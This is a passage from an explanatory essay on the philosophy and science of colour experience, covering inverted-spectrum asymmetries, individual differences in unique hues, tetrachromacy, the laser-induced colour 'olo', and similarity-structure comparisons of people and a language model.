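Even if an inversion occurred, careful tests might reveal it. A map that places similar colours close together is not symmetrical. Bernard Harrison raised this objection to undetectable inversion in the 1960s, and C. L. Hardin later developed it. Several asymmetries matter:

- **Lightness.** The most vivid yellows are light and the most vivid blues are dark. Someone with yellow and blue exchanged would say that the most vivid "blues" are lighter than the most vivid "yellows".
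- **Number of steps.** People can distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. The Munsell system, a standard set of colour samples, has purple as a main hue between blue and red but no main hue between blue and green. If red and green changed places, the many purples would have to fit into the smaller range of blue-greens, and some would look alike.
- **Pale and dark versions.** A pale bluish red is pink, which looks like a different colour, while a pale greenish yellow still looks much like a strong one. Dark yellow is brown, but dark blue is still blue.
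- **Warmth.** Red seems warm and blue seems cool, and Hardin suggests that this may not be just a learned association with fire and water.

Locke's example fails the lightness test, if we assume that his two men are otherwise normal. Palmer pointed out that three other exchanges avoid this problem: swapping red with green, swapping both yellow with blue and black with white, or making all three swaps. He preferred the red-green swap because the most vivid reds and greens do not differ greatly in lightness. Justin Broackes replied in 2007 that they differ enough for people to notice, so black and white would have to change places too, and he argued that people would also notice that.

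The lightness objection is weaker than it looks when applied to the pseudonormal man. It rests on the assumption that an inverted person has the same set of colour experiences as everyone else, attached to different objects. But in the simple model the man's lightness signal, L + M, is normal, and only the sign of L − M has changed, so he would judge a red paint to be as light or dark as other people do. If normal trichromats never see a green as vivid and as dark as that red, he would have an experience that they lack.

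The other asymmetries could reveal his inversion only if they arise after the red-green signal. If people distinguish many purples because of how cones respond to light, he would distinguish just as many, since his pigments are normal. If the reason is how the brain processes reddish signals, he should be worse than other people at telling purples apart and better at telling blue-greens apart. His words would reveal less, since he would have learned to say "pink" from the people around him. But if pink stands out because of how the brain processes reddish signals, he might judge pale and strong reds to be more alike than other people do. Researchers can now compare whole patterns of such judgements by computer, but they could still miss a subtle difference. Byrne notes that an inversion might be detectable in principle without anybody being able to know whether it occurs.

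Defenders of the argument against functionalism can instead appeal to kinds of vision other than normal human colour vision. Shoemaker pointed out that we can imagine seeing only in black, white and grey, where each shade pairs easily with its opposite. Block argued that there could be creatures much like us whose colour experiences lack the asymmetries of ours. He thinks that if functionalism is false of them, it is hard to believe that functionalism is true of us. Hardin is sceptical about such creatures, and David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argue that every possible range of colour experiences must be asymmetrical. If they are right, some test of similarity would reveal any inversion in any creature. And if Block has to rely on creatures that may not be biologically possible, inversion loses its advantage over stranger thought experiments, such as the person with no experience at all.

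An inversion that tests could detect would still be a problem for representationalism, the view that what an experience represents determines how it feels. Suppose a woman's experiences of red and green have been detectably swapped since birth. She still picks out ripe tomatoes as well as her neighbours do, and means the same by "red" as they do. If she and her neighbours all see the tomato's colour correctly, their experiences represent the same colour but feel different, and representationalism is false.

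Representationalists usually reply that she does not see it correctly. David Armstrong held that if half the population had inverted colours, one half would be wrong about the colours of things, even if nobody could tell which half. Shoemaker found it implausible that either group would be so badly mistaken. He proposed that the tomato has two further properties, one that appears to the woman and one that appears to her neighbours, so that everyone sees it correctly. This preserves a form of representationalism but adds properties that ordinary language has no names for. Hilbert and Kalderon instead accept that someone is mistaken, since they see no good argument that a person could have inverted experiences without misperceiving colours.

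## Small differences and extra dimensions: ordinary observers and tetrachromats

Small differences in colour experience are common, although nobody has found a person whose reds and greens are swapped. People who pass every colour test still disagree about which shade is pure green, and at least one woman can tell apart lights that look identical to other people. Philosophers can therefore use real cases instead of imaginary ones in their arguments about qualia.

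### Where people see pure green

Unique green is the green that looks neither bluish nor yellowish. Mollon and Jordan measured it in 97 men with normal colour vision, using lights of a single wavelength on a dark background. The average choice was 511 nm, with a standard deviation of 13 nm. If the choices had followed a bell curve exactly, about two-thirds of the men would have chosen a wavelength between 498 and 524 nm. A light of 511 nm would look slightly yellowish to a man who chose 498 nm and slightly bluish to one who chose 524 nm. The actual distribution had a longer tail towards long wavelengths, perhaps because people are worse at telling neighbouring wavelengths apart there.

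The men might all have seen the same colours and differed only over how much blue makes a green "bluish". A case from 1884 suggests that differences in how people use colour words are not the whole explanation. The Dutch eye doctor Franciscus Donders examined a Dr Sulzer, whose two eyes needed different mixtures of red and green light to match yellow, though both were within the normal range. Sulzer chose 577 nm as pure yellow with his left eye and 587 nm with his right. He presumably meant the same thing by "yellow" each time, so the same light must have looked different to each eye.

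### Why people differ

Differences in the lens cannot directly explain why people choose different wavelengths. Although the lens absorbs more short-wavelength light in some people than in others, it can only dim a light that has a single wavelength, which reduces the responses of all three cone types in the same proportion.

Differences in the cone pigments seem more promising, but they do not appear to determine the unique hues. Normal trichromats vary in their L and M pigments, and a change to one amino acid can shift the wavelength at which a pigment is most sensitive. These variants explain a good part of the normal variation in the red-green mixtures that people match to yellow. If they also determined the unique hues, people's matches should be related to their unique hues. Mollon and Jordan found no such relation for unique green, and among 50 other men the correlation between the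 matches and unique yellow was 0.01.

People also differ in how many L cones they have for each M cone. Carol Cicerone proposed in 1990 that people with more L cones see pure yellow at a shorter wavelength. Mollon and Jordan tested this in men by estimating their relative sensitivity to long wavelengths, which depends partly on the proportion of L cones. Its correlation with the wavelength the men saw as pure yellow was only 0.07. They also tested women who carry a gene for red-green dichromacy. These women usually have unusually few L or M cones, but on average they chose the same yellow as other people.

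Cone ratios may matter so little because the visual system corrects for them. Suppose a person has two L cones for every M cone, and the red-green channel subtracts the total M response from the total L response. If white light produces a response of 40 in each cone, the signal for each group of three cones would be 80 − 40 = 40, and white would look reddish. But if the channel adjusts until the average light around the person gives a signal of zero, it will halve the weight of the L cones, and the extra L cones will make no difference.

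In 1977, Joel Pokorny and Vivianne Smith suggested that unique yellow is the wavelength that produces the same ratio of L to M responses as the average illumination. The simplest form of this hypothesis is probably wrong. It implies that pigment variants should shift unique yellow, but they did not in the 50 men. Mollon and Jordan also put a white ring around the yellow light, in three tints, and the yellow that people chose did not change as the hypothesis predicted.

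Only eye colour predicted unique green. Men with light irises chose shorter wavelengths than men with medium or dark ones. People with light irises usually have less of the pigment at the back of the eye that absorbs stray short-wavelength light. Like the lens, this pigment should not affect the balance of cone responses to a single wavelength, but it does affect the balance for the mixed light from a leaf.

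Mollon and Jordan therefore suggest that people may learn what counts as pure green from their surroundings. Two people with identical cones but different eye pigmentation could agree that a certain leaf is pure green, although its light produces different cone responses in each of them. In the laboratory, they would need different single wavelengths to reproduce those responses. The lens could have an indirect effect in the same way. If this is right, people should disagree less about surfaces than about laboratory lights. Sulzer's choices fit this prediction, since he chose different yellow lights with each eye but the same yellow paper with both.

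### The shifted-spectrum argument

In 1999 Ned Block used differences like these against representationalism. His argument needs no inversion, only a small shift between two normal people. It can be set out with two characters, Brit and Mitt, from Byrne and Hilbert (2017), in *Color Relationalism and Relativism*:

1. In good light, a chip looks unique green to Brit and slightly yellowish green to Mitt. Both have normal colour vision.
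2. Neither of them is misperceiving the chip.
3. So both experiences represent the chip as having the colour it really has, which is the same colour for both.
4. But the experiences feel different.
5. So what an experience represents does not determine how it feels.

Such pairs will be rarer if people agree more about surfaces than about lights, but the argument needs only one pair. Block supported the second step by pointing out that colour vision differs on average between sexes, races and age groups. Treating one group's vision as the correct one would be arbitrary.

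Michael Tye rejects the second step and holds that one of the two observers is wrong. Byrne and Hilbert also reject it, where it appears in a similar argument that colours are relative to perceivers. On this view, if the chip is unique green, Brit sees it correctly and Mitt makes a small mistake. People make similar mistakes about whether a picture is hanging straight, and nobody concludes that straightness depends on the viewer.

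It is hard to see how anyone could find out that Brit is the one who is right. Both observers pass the standard tests, and neither a majority vote nor the official "standard observer" of 1931 has any special authority. Byrne and Hilbert accept that such facts may be unknowable. We still know that lemons are yellow and peas are yellowish green, and only the exact shade is in doubt. Byrne and Hilbert also have good reason to think that some things are unique green, or very nearly so. If someone stirs drops of blue paint into yellowish-green paint until it turns bluish green, the mixture must at some stage have been green with no trace, or almost no trace, of yellow or blue.

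This reply means that most people are slightly wrong about the exact shade of nearly everything they see. Byrne and Hilbert objected to the standard reduction view for a similar reason, that it makes dichromats wrong about nearly every hue, but the errors here are much smaller. Mitt still sees that the chip is green, whereas a dichromat who sees a satsuma as pure yellow has the wrong hue altogether.

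**Relationalists hold that colours are relative to perceivers.** They compare colours to poisons: a plant can be poisonous to people and harmless to deer, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is poisonous without saying to whom. Jonathan Cohen defended the most detailed version of this view in 2009. On his view, the chip is unique green for Brit in her circumstances and yellowish green for Mitt in his. It has both colours, so neither of them is wrong. If so, their experiences represent different properties, and the third step of Block's argument fails.

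Byrne and Hilbert's main criticism is that these relative colours are too finely divided to be the colours we see. Anything that can change how the chip looks has to be part of the relation, including the lighting, the objects nearby and the current state of the viewer's cones. Replacing a banana with an orange in a fruit bowl would give all the other fruit new relative colours, and so would looking away at a white wall for a few seconds. Things that look alike would almost never share a relative colour, and the visual system could not work out most of the conditions that define one. Shoppers also couldn't use relative colours to learn which tomatoes taste best, since a tomato's relative colour changes every time they look at it.

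A relationalist could answer that people can detect a relation without representing everything it involves. People could feel how heavy things were long before they knew that weight depends on the Earth's gravity. This helps explain how we could see relative colours, but not what colour words mean. Cohen accepts that "green" does not stand for one of these fine-grained colours, and proposes that in ordinary conversation "yellow" means something like "yellow for normal perceivers in normal conditions". But normal perceivers differ, so nothing is unique green for all of them. That makes Brit's statement that the chip is unique green false, even though relationalism was supposed to make both observers right.

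Relationalism doesn't guarantee that Brit's and Mitt's vision is accurate, either. If Brit's visual system misjudges the lighting, it may represent the chip as unique green in lighting other than the actual lighting, and the chip may not have that colour. Byrne and Hilbert conclude that no theory can guarantee that Brit and Mitt are both free from error.

**The experiences represent something finer.** Each visual system may instead detect a slightly different property of the chip, and neither property depends on who is looking. Two people can sort the same screws by length using different cut-offs, and both can sort them correctly. Brit's and Mitt's visual systems might likewise group ways of reflecting light slightly differently. Discussing colour-blindness in *Novel Colour Experiences and Their Implications*, Macpherson notes that people who see different colours can all be right if an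 object can have two colours at once. But the chip looks to Brit as though it has no yellow in it, and to Mitt as though it has some. These appearances seem to conflict, unlike the two ways of sorting screws.

The first reply seems the best, because it adds no new kinds of colour and requires only small errors. Block's argument therefore does not refute representationalism. But on all three replies, one chip in one light can look different to two normal people, and none explains why Mitt's visual system produces the yellowish appearance.

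### Women with four kinds of cone

Some people may have one more dimension of colour vision than normal trichromats. About 12 per cent of women carry a gene for anomalous trichromacy (Jordan, Deeb and colleagues, 2010, *The dimensionality of color vision in carriers of anomalous trichromacy*). A woman who carries deuteranomaly typically has genes for the normal L and M pigments on one X chromosome, and genes for the L pigment and a hybrid pigment, L′, on the other. Each of her cones uses only one of the two chromosomes, so her retina contains four types of cone: S, M, L and L′. Hessel de Vries suggested in 1948 that such women might have better colour vision than other people.

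A fourth cone type adds a fourth equation to the three that describe colour matching. Suppose a pure orange light and a mixture of red and green light both produce L, M and S responses of 60, 30 and 5, so they match for a normal trichromat. If the fourth cone type, L′, has a response of 48 to the pure light and 44 to the mixture, a woman who has this cone type and can use the difference will see that the lights don't match.

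Having four types of cone does not guarantee that the brain can use them separately. In weak tetrachromacy, the nerves combine the four responses into only three signals, so three primaries are still enough to match any light. In strong tetrachromacy, all four responses remain available, which adds a dimension to colour vision.

Jordan and colleagues looked for tetrachromacy in the mothers of colour-blind boys, testing 24 carriers of deuteranomaly and 7 carriers of protanomaly on an anomaloscope. Only one woman, whom they call cDa29, rejected every mixture of red and green as a match for yellow.

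A person might reject a match only because she has strict standards, so the researchers also used a test with right and wrong answers. Each trial had three flashes, two of pure orange light (590 nm) and one of a red-green mixture, and the participant had to pick out the mixture. The researchers varied the proportion of red and the brightness of the orange across 90 combinations. They played white noise through headphones so that participants couldn't use the clicks of the shutters as a clue.

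Eighteen carriers of deuteranomaly took this test, along with the carriers of protanomaly and 22 other people. One of the deuteranomaly carriers, cDa29, made no mistakes. The other participants, as groups, made mistakes near the mixture that matches orange for a normal trichromat. cDa29 answered an average of 1.2 seconds after the start of each 1.05-second sequence, and she was about equally quick with every mixture. Her results were similar two months later. Her judgements of similarity between colours also suggested that her colour vision had an extra dimension, and her genes indicated three well-separated pigments in the long-wavelength range, where most people have two.

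It is unclear why the other carriers did not benefit. Konstantakopoulou, Rodriguez-Carmona and Barbur (2012), in *Processing of color signals in female carriers of color vision deficiency*, suggest that the visual system may pool signals from hybrid cones with those from the normal type they most resemble. Another possibility is that the hybrid pigment is too similar to a normal one to be much use. The evidence for human tetrachromacy depends mainly on one woman, but her results are hard to explain in any other way.

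### Finer shades or new colours?

Someone who can tell more lights apart must have more colour experiences, unless she tells some of them apart without any difference in experience. Newall (2025), in *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, asks whether the extra experiences are finer shades of familiar colours or hues that trichromats have never seen, as different from the familiar ones as red and green are from yellow and blue.

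C. L. Hardin imagined the second possibility in 1993. He described a "visual superwoman" with a third opponent channel for colour, who pities the rest of us. In 2014 he thought that cDa29 was probably not such a person, and complained that nobody had asked her what her experience was like. Macpherson sets out two accounts. Trichromats may see only some of the colours that a tetrachromat sees, or the two groups may see the same colours in different degrees of detail. She counts the tetrachromat's colours as "novel" on either account, because she applies the word to any hue beyond those of normal trichromatic vision. Newall reserves it for wholly new hues, and argues that cDa29 sees at least one:

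1. Mixtures of red and green light look like a continuous series that runs from red through orange and yellow to green.
2. The pure orange light looks different to cDa29 from every mixture in the series.
3. Every familiar shade between red and yellow is somewhere in the series.
4. So the orange light looks to her like a colour that trichromats never see.

The third step is doubtful because colours differ in saturation as well as hue. Trichromats see a similar mismatch with spectral blue-green, which looks more vivid than any mixture of blue and green light, but nobody infers that it has an unknown hue. The orange light might likewise look to cDa29 like a familiar colour, but more vivid or less pink than any of the mixtures.

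Newall finds support in an earlier study by Jordan and Mollon (1993), who asked women why they refused to match yellow with a mixture of red and green. One replied that the mixture was "simply the wrong kind of orange", and others said it looked pink. Newall thinks these women were using "orange" for a hue that trichromats never see. They would have learned the word from oranges and orange paint, which reflect orange wavelengths.

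The word "pink" also fits a simpler explanation. The S cones hardly respond to any of the lights in these tests, so normal trichromats can distinguish them only by brightness and by L − M, and the yellow-blue channel adds no information. If the L′ cones feed into that channel, the red-green mixture in the example above would give a yellow signal 4 units weaker than the pure orange, so it would look slightly less yellow and therefore pinker. The woman would see the difference as one between familiar colours. Newall objects that feeding the fourth cone into the usual channels would not let anyone reject a normal match, but this holds only if all the channels combine the L′ response with the others in the same way.

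A stronger argument for new colours is that four dimensions do not fit into three. Familiar colours vary in hue, saturation and lightness. If a woman can distinguish lights by four independent signals across the whole range of colours, and her experience changes smoothly with those signals, then her experience must also vary in a fourth way. The orange lights cover too small a range to show that cDa29 has this ability. Researchers would need to test whether she can match every light with three well-chosen primaries.

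Tetrachromats' descriptions of colours are even less helpful than dichromats'. Concetta Antico, a painter with the genes for a fourth cone, describes lilacs and emeralds where other people see grey. Newall suggests that she uses ordinary words for unfamiliar colours. This is possible, since red-green dichromats use "red" and "green" without trouble, but it also means that her words aren't evidence that the colours are unfamiliar. cDa29, a doctor in northern England, had no idea that her vision was unusual, and Newall knows of no interview with her.

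### Olo

Researchers can also give a trichromat a combination of cone signals that no ordinary light produces, such as a response from the M cones alone, and ask what it looks like. Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to produce this response by aiming laser light at the M cones.

Fong and colleagues first mapped between 1,000 and 2,000 cones in each participant's retina and identified each one's type. During the experiment they tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and delivered about 100,000 tiny doses of laser light a second to the chosen cones. The participant saw a coloured square slightly less than 1 degree wide, about 4 degrees from where they were looking. The researchers named the colour "olo".

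Five people with normal colour vision made 222 colour matches, including matches to other colours produced in the same way. Three of them were co-authors, who knew the purpose of the study but not which condition they were seeing. All five had to add white light to the olo square before it matched light of nearly a single wavelength, between 501 and 512 nm. Natural blue-greens get no more vivid than this light, so olo was more saturated than any of them. The participants rated olo's saturation 4 out of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for the lights of nearly a single wavelength. When the researchers aimed the laser two cones away from its targets, the participants saw the laser's ordinary colour instead.

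Fong and colleagues estimate that the targeted M cones absorbed only a third of the light that all the cones absorbed, and that neighbouring cones absorbed the rest. In a retina with 60 per cent L cones and 32 per cent M cones, this would give each M cone about two and a half times as much light as each L cone. A perfect version of the experiment would give the L cones no light, and might produce an even more saturated colour.

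Whether olo is a new colour is disputed. In a BBC report relayed by Insight News' *scientists claim to have discovered colour not seen before*, other experts called the claim "open to argument". The matches are good evidence that people do not normally see anything so saturated. But the participants called it "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish", so it seems to be an extreme version of a familiar hue. People could already see unusually vivid colours briefly after staring at a strong light of a suitable colour, and Macpherson counts those as novel if they exist. By her standard olo is probably new, but by Newall's it isn't, because it resembles blue-green far more than red resembles yellow.

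The simple opponent model does not predict this hue. In the model, a pure M response makes L − M negative, which means green, and (L + M) − S positive, which means yellow, so olo should look yellowish green. The participants saw a bluish green instead. Adding white light can change a colour's hue, so their matches may be slightly off, but they also described undiluted olo as bluish. In an earlier experiment, *Sensations from a single M-cone depend on the activity of surrounding S-cones*, Schmidt, Sabesan and colleagues (2018) stimulated cones one at a time. Most L and M cones produced a sensation of white, but M cones produced blue more often than L cones did. M cones thus seem to contribute to blue, contrary to the simple model.

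In *Do we see colour the same way?*, Rakovich (2025) suggests that olo will look the same to different people because it does not depend on the surroundings or on a material. The experiment does not show this, because it controls which cones respond, and people with similar cones still differ in their unique hues. The same responses may therefore lead to different experiences.

Olo extends the familiar range of colours without adding a dimension to it. Fong and colleagues suggest that the same equipment could send the brain the signals of a fourth cone type, by treating some of a person's cones as though they contained a different pigment. It could give a dichromat the signals of a third type in the same way. Unlike the gene-treated monkeys, these people could say whether they saw a new hue or only a new pattern of familiar ones.

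## Comparing colour experiences by their similarity structure

The colour words that dichromats and tetrachromats use are poor evidence of how colours look to them. The neuroscientists Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Masafumi Oizumi lead a research programme that compares people's colour experiences without relying on these words. Participants only rate how similar two colours look. The researchers use thousands of these ratings to estimate a pattern in which, for example, orange is close to red and far from blue. They call this pattern a qualia structure.

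Shepard and Cooper had already used similarity judgements in 1992 to map colour-blind people's colours, but Tsuchiya and Oizumi's group compares such maps in a new way. The usual method is to check whether each colour chip has the same position in both maps. This assumes that one person's experience of the red chip corresponds to the other's, which Locke's story of the violet and the marigold calls into question. The group instead removes the labels from both maps, has a computer find the best way to lay one over the other, and then restores the labels to see whether red lines up with red.

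### Matching colours without their names

Suppose a trichromat rates the difference between red and green as 10, between red and blue as 9, and between green and blue as 7. A dichromat who can barely tell red from green rates the same pairs 1, 8 and 8. To measure how badly a matching fits, the computer takes each pair of the trichromat's colours, finds the difference between its rating and the dichromat's rating for the matched pair, and squares it. It then adds up the squares.

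| Trichromat's red, green and blue go to the dichromat's | Squared differences | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| red, green, blue | 81 + 1 + 1 | 83 |
| red, blue, green | 4 + 64 + 1 | 69 |
| blue, red, green | 4 + 1 + 36 | 41 |

The best-fitting matching is wrong because it matches the trichromat's red with the dichromat's blue. The closest pair is green and blue for the trichromat but red and green for the dichromat, so the best fit matches these pairs with each other, which leaves red matched with blue. Three more matchings differ only in swapping the dichromat's red and green. Both are at a distance of 8 from blue, so the swap doesn't change how well a matching fits.

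If the second person were another trichromat, with distances of 9, 8 and 7, matching each colour to itself would give a mismatch of 2, and every other matching would give a larger one.

The method can also detect some colour swaps. Red things might look green to someone, and green things red, while their experiences are otherwise like the first trichromat's. Judging the same three chips, this person would give distances of 10, 7 and 9. Matching each chip to itself gives a total mismatch of 8, but matching red to green and green to red gives a mismatch of 0, so the computer finds the swap. This works only because colour space is asymmetric. If red and green were equally far from blue, both matchings would give a mismatch of 0, and the computer could not detect the swap.

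Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues use a general version of this cost called the Gromov-Wasserstein distance:

GWD = min over Γ of Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is how different colours i and j look to the first group, and D′ₖₗ is how different colours k and l look to the second. The weight Γᵢₖ is roughly the probability that colour i for the first group corresponds to colour k for the second. The sum runs over every combination of i, j, k and l, and the computer looks for the weights that make it smallest. In the example with three colours, each weight is either one third or zero and the formula counts every pair twice, so it gives 18.4 for matching each colour to itself and 9.1 for the best matching, which are two ninths of the costs in the table. The weights can also match one colour partly to each of several others.

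Three colours have only six one-to-one matchings, but 93 colours have more than 10¹⁴⁴, too many for any computer to try. The program therefore starts from random weights and adjusts them until no small change reduces the mismatch between the two similarity structures. An added term that favours spread-out weights makes the search easier. The result may not be the best matching overall, so the researchers run the search hundreds of times and keep the result with the smallest mismatch.

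### Ninety-three colours

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested the method on people with typical colour vision and people who said they were colour-blind. Participants worked online, on their own screens. In each trial they saw two coloured discs on a grey background for a quarter of a second, then rated how different the discs looked. People with typical vision used a scale from 0 to 7, and colour-blind people used one from −4 to 4 with no zero.

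The researchers excluded volunteers who failed attention checks or whose ratings changed too much when pairs were repeated. Anyone who reported being colour-blind also took an online Ishihara test with 28 plates. The researchers excluded those who read more than 80 per cent of the 16 ordinary plates. The other 12 plates had colours altered so that colour-blind people could read them, so people who failed many of these were probably pretending. Only 257 of the 548 volunteers who said they were colour-blind remained, along with 426 of the 488 with typical vision.

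Ninety-three colours make 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no participant judged more than 162 of them. The researchers therefore pooled the answers of 128 people at a time and estimated one structure for each group. They drew 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison. The table gives the average share of colours that the computer matched to themselves, and the share for which the right colour was among the computer's three or five most likely choices. The correlations come from one example of each comparison. Calculating them, unlike the matching, requires assuming that one group's red corresponds to the other group's red.

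| Groups compared | Matched to itself | In the top three | In the top five | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% | 0.88 |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% | 0.91 |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% | 0.66 |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% | |

When both groups had typical vision, the computer matched about half of the colours exactly and nearly all the others to a close neighbour. It had no information about which colour was which, so people with typical vision must share a similarity structure detailed enough to identify individual shades. Colour-blind groups matched each other just as well, although they included people with both mild and severe defects.

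Matching between the colour-blind and colour-typical groups was barely better than chance. The two structures have similar broad layouts, which explains their fairly high correlation of 0.66, but they differ in one region, where the colour-blind groups' reds lie close to their greens. Kawakita and colleagues simulated pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7, and the computer's success in matching them ranged from almost perfect to no better than chance.

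Some colours may still look the same to both groups despite this failure. On the standard reduction view, yellow looks alike to trichromats and dichromats, and a red chip and a green chip may both look yellow to a dichromat. The correct matching would then pair the dichromat's experiences of both chips with the trichromat's yellow, and none with the trichromat's red. The usual form of the calculation cannot produce this matching, because it gives every colour in each set the same total weight. The alien view also predicts a failed match, so the result does not help to decide which hues colour-blind people see. It does confirm on a large scale that colours are related differently for the two groups, as confusion lines imply.

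### From groups to individuals

Locke asked about two people, and a group's average can hide differences between its members. Suppose three people in ten had red and green swapped. With the invented distances above, the average distances for any large group would be 10, 8.4 and 7.6. Two such groups would match perfectly, red to red, although some members of each group differed from others as much as Locke's two men. If only about one man in 700 has swapped colours, as Piantanida thought, a group of 128 would usually contain no such person, and one such person would barely change the average.

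Oizumi accepted this limit in a University of Tokyo press release, saying that the team "could not say anything about individual differences". Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching one person with another would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person, nearly one for every pair of the 93 colours. Their participants judged 162 pairs twice in about 40 minutes, so judging every pair once at that speed would take about nine hours. Togashi, Oizumi and colleagues have since turned to comparing individuals in *Robust individual alignment of color qualia structures* (2026), and in the longer term they aim to sort people into types by the structure of their colour experience.

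Brain imaging already offers another way to compare individuals. In 2025 Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels of the University of Tübingen scanned 15 people while they looked at reds, greens and yellows. According to the university's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing*, a program trained on some people's brain activity could work out which colours other people were seeing. Colours must therefore produce partly similar patterns of activity in different brains.

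This method uses colour labels, since the program learns which pattern goes with red light. If a pseudonormal man's red-green signals stayed reversed all the way to the cortex, a program trained on other people should tend to mistake his reds for greens, even if he passed every colour test. If his brain had sorted the signals in the usual way, the program should read his colours correctly. No such man is known. In Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, Bartels said that the findings cannot show how it feels to see red.

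### Do the judgements come from seeing or from language?

Participants asked how similar two colours look might answer partly from knowledge. Everyone learns that pink is a kind of red and that orange lies between red and yellow. Shepard and Cooper's colour-blind participants produced an almost normal colour circle when they had only the colour names to judge. The same experiment included blind people, and even people who have never seen any colour give nearly normal answers when asked to compare colours by name. They must have learned the structure from the way other people talk, so a normal structure in someone's answers doesn't show that the person has normal colour experiences, or any colour experiences at all.

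Young children can help show whether the similarity structure comes from colour vocabulary, because they are still learning the words. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes how Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues collected similarity judgements from Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults. The children's structures were close to the adults' at every age and in both countries, though their answers on certain pairs of colours became more like the adults' as they got older. Moriguchi had not expected this much consistency, since children's use of colour names changes a great deal over those years. The finding makes it unlikely that the structure comes mainly from vocabulary, but vocabulary may still have some influence. Even three-year-olds know some colour words, and the small changes with age might come from learning more of them.

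Kawakita and colleagues' colour-blind participants, who were adults with a full colour vocabulary, are better evidence on this point. If people judged the discs mainly by naming them and recalling how the names relate, the colour-blind groups should have produced something like the normal structure, as Shepard and Cooper's participants did with names alone. Instead, their reds and greens came out close together. A quarter of a second also leaves little time for naming, and many of the 93 colours have no common name.

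### A language model with a human colour structure

A language model, which learns from text, can also produce a normal colour structure. In *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024) gave the same 93 colours to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers gave the models no pictures, only a hex code for each colour (six characters that specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should produce), and asked for similarity ratings from 0 to 7. They averaged five runs for each model.

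They also calculated distances between colours with two simple formulas to check whether a model could succeed by doing arithmetic on the codes. RGB distance compares the amounts of the three screen lights. LAB distance comes from a standard system for predicting how different two colours look. The table shows how well each structure matched that of the 426 people with typical vision.

| Source of the structure | Correlation | Colours matched to themselves |
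|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |
| Colour-blind people | 0.57 | 7.5% |

GPT-4 matched people with typical vision better than two groups of such people had matched each other, but the comparison favoured GPT-4. Its structure came from complete sets of ratings, and the researchers compared it with the average of all 426 people, which contains less random error than the average of 128. Its success must come largely from the text it learned from, most of it written by people with typical colour vision, and in that respect it resembles the blind participants. A version of GPT-4 given coloured patches did slightly worse than the one given colour codes.

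The LAB result shows that a match can fail even when the experiences being compared are alike, because two scales can stretch large and small differences unequally. Colour scientists fitted LAB to the judgements of people with normal colour vision, mostly of small differences, yet it fails to match normal judgements of 93 colours that are often very different from each other. Typical and colour-blind people also used different rating scales. In the colour-blind groups, red and green are too close together, and too predictably so, for the scales to be the cause, but the scales might have lowered the matching rate further.

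Kawakita and colleagues use the language model to illustrate a limit of their own method, and conclude that a structure matching the human one is not enough to show that a system has human experiences. They do not claim that such models are conscious.

The language model example shows that a being can give answers with the right structure without our having any reason to think that it experiences colour, but not that two beings who do experience colour could share a structure and still differ in how red looks to them. For people, we have other reasons to think that there is experience behind the answers, so the open question is whether red could look different to two people with the same structure. The best support for that possibility is still Shoemaker's idea of a symmetrical range of experiences, such as vision in greys only.

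### Necessary but not sufficient

Kawakita and colleagues treat a match as a necessary condition for two people to have the same colour experiences. If the experiences are the same, the similarities between them must be too. But the researchers have only ratings, which might differ even when the experiences don't, for instance if one person gives more weight to lightness and the other to hue. The researchers accept that judgements may reflect concepts and other thoughts as well as experience, and call their measured structures approximations. They also cannot apply the condition strictly, because an exact match would pair every colour with itself, and only half of the colours did so between groups with typical vision. Random error probably explains most of the other half, but the method cannot separate error from small real differences.

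The philosopher Keith Allen, who led the York interviews with colour-blind people, argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* against the conclusion that some press reports drew from this research. He takes the programme's hypothesis to be that people with the same overall structure have identical experiences, and that people with different structures have different ones. The first claim goes further than Kawakita and colleagues do, and Allen rejects it using the cases of inverted colours, language models and "philosophical zombies", imaginary people who behave like us but experience nothing.

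His other objection is that if an experience is fixed by its relations to all the others, one difference anywhere in the structure changes the relations throughout it. If red looks different to two people, every other colour must then look different to them as well.

On this idea, a dichromat's yellow and blue could not be the same as a trichromat's, because the dichromat's reds and greens are related differently. The reduction view would then be false without any experiments. Even a mildly deuteranomalous man's greys and blues would all differ from other people's, because his reds were a little weak. People with one colour-blind eye seem to be evidence against this. RH found lights that looked the same to both of his eyes, although the colours he saw through one eye had a very different structure from those he saw through the other. A defender could answer that the relevant structure includes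 everything a person can experience through either eye, so RH had only one. But then RH's matches are not evidence about people who are colour-blind in both eyes, and the idea becomes very hard to test.

A more modest claim, that similar structures make similar experiences more likely, avoids the problem. The more relations a structure includes, the fewer sets of experiences will fit it. Kawakita and colleagues suggest adding comparisons across the senses, such as how similar a musical note is to a given colour. If red seems warm or loud to someone and green does not, a red-green swap that fitted all their colour judgements might not fit their comparisons of colours with heat or sound. But learned associations could produce the same answers, since blind people and language models have also learned to call red warm.

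### Structure inside a single experience

Some researchers think the programme starts from the wrong kind of structure. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, the quality of an experience is a structure within that experience, and does not depend on what other experiences the person has or could have. The theory starts from features that its supporters find in every experience, such as unity and specificity, and translates each into a requirement on how the parts of a physical system affect one another. Applying these requirements to a set of neurons in a given state yields a detailed causal structure, and the theory identifies how the experience feels with the shape of that structure.

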